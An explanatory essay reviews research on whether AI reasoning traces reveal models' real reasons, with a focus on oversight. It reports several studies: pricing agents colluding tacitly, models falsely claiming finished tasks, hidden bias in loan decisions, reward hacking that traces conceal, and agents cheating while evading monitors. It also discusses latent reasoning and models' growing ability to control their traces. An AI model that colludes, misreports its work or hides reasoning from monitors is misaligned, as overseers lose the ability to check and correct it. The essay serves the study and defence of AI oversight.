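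The cases where traces revealed little fit the argument from necessity. In one test, some models claimed to have finished a task even though the tools it required didn't work. A model can tell that lie without calculating anything, and some traces gave no sign of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports very low monitorability scores on a test of whether models side with the user in personal disputes. As with Young's hints, traces revealed least about social pressure.

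Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" improved monitoring, especially after short traces. They helped more when the monitor could read the trace the model wrote before replying than when it saw only the reply. Hao and colleagues also found that models seldom gave the inserted reason when asked.

### Do collusive sellers write unfaithful traces?

Lee and Park (2026) applied these ideas to the pricing game in *Faithful yet Collusive*. Nine models played 300-round games against copies of themselves. All nine played with two sellers, and eight also played with three. Each seller's prompt included the previous prices, that seller's total profit, and an instruction to reason step by step before naming a price.

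The collusion score is the profit gain used earlier, with 0 for Nash profits and 1 for monopoly profits. The structural faithfulness score compares the cause-and-effect links stated in the traces with those found in behaviour. The links are among four quantities: the seller's price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit. Another model read the traces and listed the stated links, such as "my rival's price affects my sales". Lee and Park identified the links in behaviour by running statistical tests on the records of prices and sales, mainly to see whether past values of one quantity helped predict another.

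Let J be the share of linked pairs, out of all those in either set, that appear in both. Let D be the share of these common pairs whose direction also agrees. The score is

(3J + 2D + 1) / 6

If there are three links in the traces and three in the records, and two are the same, then J is 2/4. If both common links point the same way in the traces as in the records, D is 1 and the score is 0.75. The scale is generous, since two of the four distinct links have no counterpart. The score also can't fall below 0.17. Lee and Park describe a further step that rescales it to run from 0 to 1, but GPT-5's published score matches the formula without that step.

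They also measured intent, using word lists to classify each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified a price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above it, and neutral if it was close to it. Intent divergence is 0 if the two sets of labels have the same proportions and 1 if they share no labels.

| Model | Collusion, two sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers | Intent divergence, two sellers | Collusion, three sellers |
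|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.096 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.937 | 0.232 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | 0.892 | 0.226 | 0.096 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.298 | 0.856 | 0.333 | −0.548 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.815 | 0.773 | 0.463 | −0.684 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.887 | 0.681 | 0.334 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.134 | 0.699 | 0.411 | −0.585 |
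| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | 0.672 | 0.352 | −1.573 |

The most collusive model, Sonnet 4.5, had one of the lowest structural faithfulness scores, while GPT-5 had the highest and still kept prices well above the Nash level. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and structural faithfulness across the nine models (p = 0.43), but the correlation calculated from the scores in the table is +0.50 (p ≈ 0.17), which would suggest that more collusive models tended to have more faithful traces. Neither correlation is statistically significant. For three sellers, Lee and Park measured faithfulness differently and report a correlation of 0.25, which is also not significant.

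A faithful trace does not show that a seller is competing. A seller might write, "My rival matches my price, so I'll hold at 1.90." This could accurately state its reasons, and it describes tacit collusion without naming it. A monitor that looks only for dishonest traces would miss the collusion.

The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that monitoring traces can't detect collusion. The experiment doesn't show this, because no monitor tried to pick out the collusive runs by reading the traces. Lee and Park themselves say that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone.

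#### How much the scores can bear

Each model had only 6 or 10 runs with two sellers, split between two prompts. With nine models, a rank correlation must be about 0.7 in size to reach significance, so a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed.

The collusion scores also look too high. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.042 under one prompt, but a score above 1 would mean that the two sellers jointly earned more than the monopoly profit, which is impossible. The paper's appendix gives Nash and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316, whereas the usual values for this game are 0.223 and 0.337. If the scores were calculated from the appendix's figures, Sonnet 4.5 should score about 0.79 and GPT-5 about 0.30. The correction would not change the ranking or the rank correlation.

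The inferred causes are a more serious problem. They are inferred by using past values to predict later ones, which works only if prices move. With three sellers, Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds in a typical run and stayed there. If a seller holds its price because it expects retaliation, and its rival never cuts, the records contain no response to detect. A trace that accurately gave retaliation as the reason would then count as unfaithful. The links between price, sales and profit follow from the demand formula whatever the seller's reasoning was. The intent measure has a similar gap, because it labels two sellers as neutral when both hold the monopoly price.

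Lee and Park studied reasoning that was requested in a prompt and limited to 1,024 tokens. Models such as GPT-5 can also write a native trace, which their developers don't fully disclose. Young found a gap between traces and responses, which suggests that requested reasoning and native traces could differ considerably.

### Evidence from behaviour

A trace is good evidence for some claims about a decision. It shows which figures and arguments were in the context when the model chose. If it omits Offer A's discount, a reader can see that the total is wrong. A plan to cheat or to match a rival's prices is a strong reason to investigate. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model did neither, particularly when it could make the choice without writing out any steps.

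To find out whether a factor the trace doesn't mention affects a choice, someone has to vary that factor and see whether the choice changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this test for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One model proposed factors that might matter and, for each factor, wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. The researchers then counted how often the decision changed in each direction. Chance alone should produce about as many changes one way as the other, so a clear imbalance shows that the factor has an effect.

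In the loan task, the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances unchanged. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of traces, each of which would have looked reasonable by itself, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

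All seven models had at least one such hidden factor, mostly with effects of 2 to 6 points. Where gender or ethnicity had an unmentioned effect, it favoured women and minority applicants. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed factors because rewriting an application can change more than the intended factor.

A firm could test its purchasing agent in the same way, by swapping the suppliers' names while keeping prices and terms identical. An investigator could give a pricing agent invented histories in which a rival cuts its price, and see whether the agent retaliates. Lee and Park recommend such tests alongside checks on actual prices, though they warn that an agent might adapt if it detects the test. Riemer and colleagues made agents more or less collusive without changing how collusive their traces looked, which also favours testing conduct. Keppo and colleagues add that enforcement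 against tacit collusion by human executives already targets conduct, because nobody can verify how they arrived at a high price.

Behavioural tests can only find factors that somebody thinks to vary, and they measure average effects. In the loan experiment, religion shifted Claude's decisions by 3.7 points overall, but that doesn't show whether religion decided a particular applicant's case. An investigator could get closer by running the same application many times with and without the sentence about religion, but would still learn only how much the sentence changed the odds.

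## Will the deliberation remain visible?

A trace is evidence about a decision only if somebody can read it and the model still writes its important steps there. Neither condition is certain to hold, because developers hide many raw traces from their customers and the newest models can do more of their work without writing it down.

### Who gets to read the trace

A user may receive the raw trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines has the raw trace, because the software must keep it in the context to generate the next token. With a hosted model, the developer decides which of these the user receives.

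When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it withheld the raw trace and showed users a model-written summary. Its reasons were partly commercial. It also wanted to read the trace for signs of trouble, so it didn't want to train the model to write only acceptable thoughts, and it didn't want users to see the unfiltered result. OpenAI was still hiding GPT-6 Astra's reasoning when ARC Prize tested that model in September 2026. Anthropic and Google moved their main hosted models to summaries in 2025. The terms differ between models and can change with a new release, so a firm has to check them for the exact model it uses.

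A firm that has to explain a decision can therefore have less evidence than the developer. Suppose a manager's remark swayed a series of purchases, 70% of the traces mention it, and the summaries keep 80% of those mentions. The firm will see the remark in 56% of cases. In the rest, the firm can't tell whether the remark was missing from the trace or only from the summary. The developer could check the traces, but the firm will have to answer a rejected supplier's complaint.

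### Better models need to write less

Two reports from late 2026 found that traces are becoming less useful for oversight. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2, 2026) covers tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs on leading models before their release. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute had warned of this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts.

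OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) studied how well models reason without writing a reasoning trace, and how well they can control what they write in one. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

One cause is better prediction of text. A base model's perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If it gives the tokens that come next a typical probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity lead to better reasoning without a written trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and calls on all leading developers to publish their own evidence.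 This effect is hard to avoid because the purpose of the first stage of training is to lower perplexity.

It also weakens the argument from necessity, that a model has to write out any calculation too long for one forward pass. Suppose a restocking plan involves six dependent steps. A model that can do three steps in a single pass has to write at least one intermediate result, where a reader can find it, but a model that can do all six may write only the order. The UK institute found that Astra was by far the best of OpenAI's GPT models at mathematics without written steps. The institute cautioned that some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data.

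A shorter trace isn't always less informative, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less intermediate text. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its larger sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. That is fair if the missing text is a false start, such as a total of 693 that the model would have corrected later. But if the model no longer writes any totals, the reader can't use them to spot a forgotten discount.

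### Control over the trace

Controllability is the share of traces in which a model obeys an instruction about the trace itself, such as to avoid a certain word. A model with little control over its trace would probably struggle to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, which scored low, from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often continued to disobey the instruction after noting in their traces that they were failing to comply.

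According to its system card, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces of roughly 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 had done so in only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase controllability. OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced it, so the effect may depend on details of the training that nobody has identified yet.

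A model may be able to control its reasoning trace without doing so unprompted. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any current model, and that nobody noticed when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. Its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when instructed to.

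In OpenAI's tests of Astra, monitors that read only the trace caught less than they had with earlier models, but monitors that also saw the model's actions still worked reliably. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company's ability to rely on reading traces is diminishing.

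### Loops inside the model

A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times for each token. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times applies 100 layers in sequence (40 + 20 × 3) without adding parameters or generating more text.

A fixed number of loops still limits how much sequential work a model can do without writing out intermediate results. A model could avoid this limit through full latent reasoning, which means carrying its final internal numbers from one token to the next instead of starting each pass from the written text. At 100 layers per token, 1,000 tokens would then add up to 100,000 layers of sequential work, and the model would have no reason to write any of the intermediate steps in readable form.

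The claim that Astra uses loops comes from press reports. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch article about the original story, which The Information published on September 1, shortly before Astra's release. Pachocki responded that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This limits how much looping there can be, but doesn't describe the design.

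A factor of two could still matter, because in the rotation experiment by He and colleagues, each doubling of the number of layers let a small transformer track nearly four times as many rotations. OpenAI's November study also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. But neither result shows how much of Astra's change comes from its architecture. OpenAI attributes the change to greater capability, and Raschka sees no evidence that looping shortened the traces.

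Outsiders can't settle this without more information. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to report such changes and described reading traces as a promising but fragile method of oversight. Pachocki was a co-author of that paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose, above all, their models' opaque serial depth, which is the number of operations a model can do in sequence without passing through readable text. An outside evaluator could verify this figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. The disclosures would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that the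 developer uses only internally. Developers would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability.

Redwood Research also wants developers to disclose whether agents can communicate through internal numbers instead of text. This could matter more to a competition authority than the length of a trace, because two pricing agents could exchange such numbers to reach an agreement without any readable messages.

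### Training that touches the trace

Google measured what happens when the process that assigns rewards can see the trace, using a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng).

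If the first figure reflects the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. The hacks that the model mentioned in its traces fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

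Smaller amounts of trace grading may do less harm. OpenAI aims not to grade traces, but found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused, in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

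Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten traces, because customers pay for tokens and wait for them to be generated. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers with less text. On hard science questions, its average trace shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. A score from 0 to 4, which combines legibility with coverage of the necessary reasoning, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. That loss is modest for such a large cut, but the shorter traces could still omit a step that a monitor needs.

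*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), however, argues that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can make traces more monitorable even when nobody is aiming for that. Google's comparison run fits a weaker version of that claim, since its traces remained about as open as before. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, because a model can still write down its plans by default while becoming better able to leave them out.

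### Rewarding an informative trace

Anwar and colleagues also tried to restore traces that earlier training had made less informative. They rewarded each trace for its mutual information with the output, meaning how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already does. The model writes a group of n traces for one prompt, as in GRPO, and the software calculates how probable each output would have been after every trace in the group. The reward for trace i is

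(1 / length of output i) × ln [ P(output i | prompt, trace i) / average over all n traces of P(output i | prompt, trace) ]

Suppose the model writes four traces about the two offers. Two include the discount and make "A" 99% likely, and the other two leave it out and make "A" 1% likely. The average probability of "A" is 0.5, so a trace that includes the discount and ends in "A" gets a reward of ln(0.99 / 0.5), or about 0.68. A trace that leaves out the discount and ends in "B" gets the same reward, because the reward depends on how informative the trace is, not on whether the answer is right. If all four traces were vague and left "A" at 50%, each would get ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

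The researchers capped the reward for the most informative quarter of traces so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "hmm" before every A. The method uses no monitor, so it can't teach the model to fool a particular one.

They tested it on a coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor, and on a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and conceal its reasons:

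| Before → after the new training | Coding model | Support model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cheating or denial | 86.3% → 26.6% | 55.6% → 24.5% |
| Share of those that the monitor caught | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| Cheating or denial that escaped the monitor, share of all cases | about 85% → 17% | about 34% → 2% |

False alarms on the coding model rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The new traces were longer, but when the researchers rewarded length alone, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating in traces of about the same length. For the model with shortened traces, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings, but it recovered only 24% on AIME problems.

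Much of the improvement came from a change in the coding model's behaviour. It mostly switched to traces that led to honest programs, rather than continuing to cheat and admitting it in its traces. That is welcome in this case, but a firm that trained its pricing agent this way might find that the agent's prices had changed along with its explanations.

A model can also earn the full reward without disclosing what decided its choice. In the purchase that the manager's remark decided, a trace that gives faster delivery as the reason for choosing B predicts the choice perfectly without mentioning the remark. Anwar and colleagues did find that their training made traces more faithful in the coding and support tests, but it didn't increase the traces' influence on the output on safety benchmarks. They also don't know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

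The same measure can be part of the original training. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) used it alongside a task reward and a reward from a monitor. In one experiment, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean.

### Accountability without a trace

In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability if nobody can monitor it. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, and insist that advances in capabilities must not reduce scrutiny.

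The argument is strongest where the legality of an act depends on the reason for it. A bank may refuse a loan because of the applicant's debts but not because of their religion, and the two refusals can look identical from outside. Competition law likewise distinguishes an agreement to keep prices high from similar prices that each seller chose alone. A missing trace does less damage where only the act matters. If a purchasing agent orders from Offer B, the firm owes 660 regardless of the agent's reasoning.

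One could object that courts cannot read people's thoughts either, and rely on conduct, documents and testimony instead. A model's later explanation of a choice is poor evidence, because the reason it gives is often not the real one. But an investigator can run a model again with one fact changed, which is impossible with a person. The definition of monitorability in UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) allows for such tests, because it includes actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

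A firm that wants to make such an investigation possible would need to keep more than the answer:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Model version, effort setting and system prompt | Running the same system again |
| The full context, including price histories and saved notes | Repeating the decision and varying one fact at a time |
| Results from tools and verifiers, including rejected answers | Finding out how many attempts came before the accepted one |
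| The action, its time and the person who approved it | Linking the decision to its consequences and to someone responsible |

If the manager's remark raises the chance of choosing B from 50% to 60%, an investigator must rerun the decision about 200 times with the remark and 200 times without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. The developer may have withdrawn the model before an investigation begins, so a firm with important decisions to defend should run these tests while the model is still available.

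A firm can also have ordinary software make the final choice instead of the model. Suppose the model only fills in a form with each offer's total cost and delivery time, and the software adds 5 to the cost for each day of waiting and picks the lower sum. Offer A costs 628.20 and takes 12 days, which makes 688.20. Offer B costs 660 and takes 5 days, which makes 685, so the software orders from B. The form and the rule fully explain the choice, even if no one can read the model's trace.

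The manager's remark could still influence the model's estimates. If the model had estimated six days for Offer B instead of five, B would have come to 690 and lost. But the firm can check a delivery estimate against the date the parts arrive.
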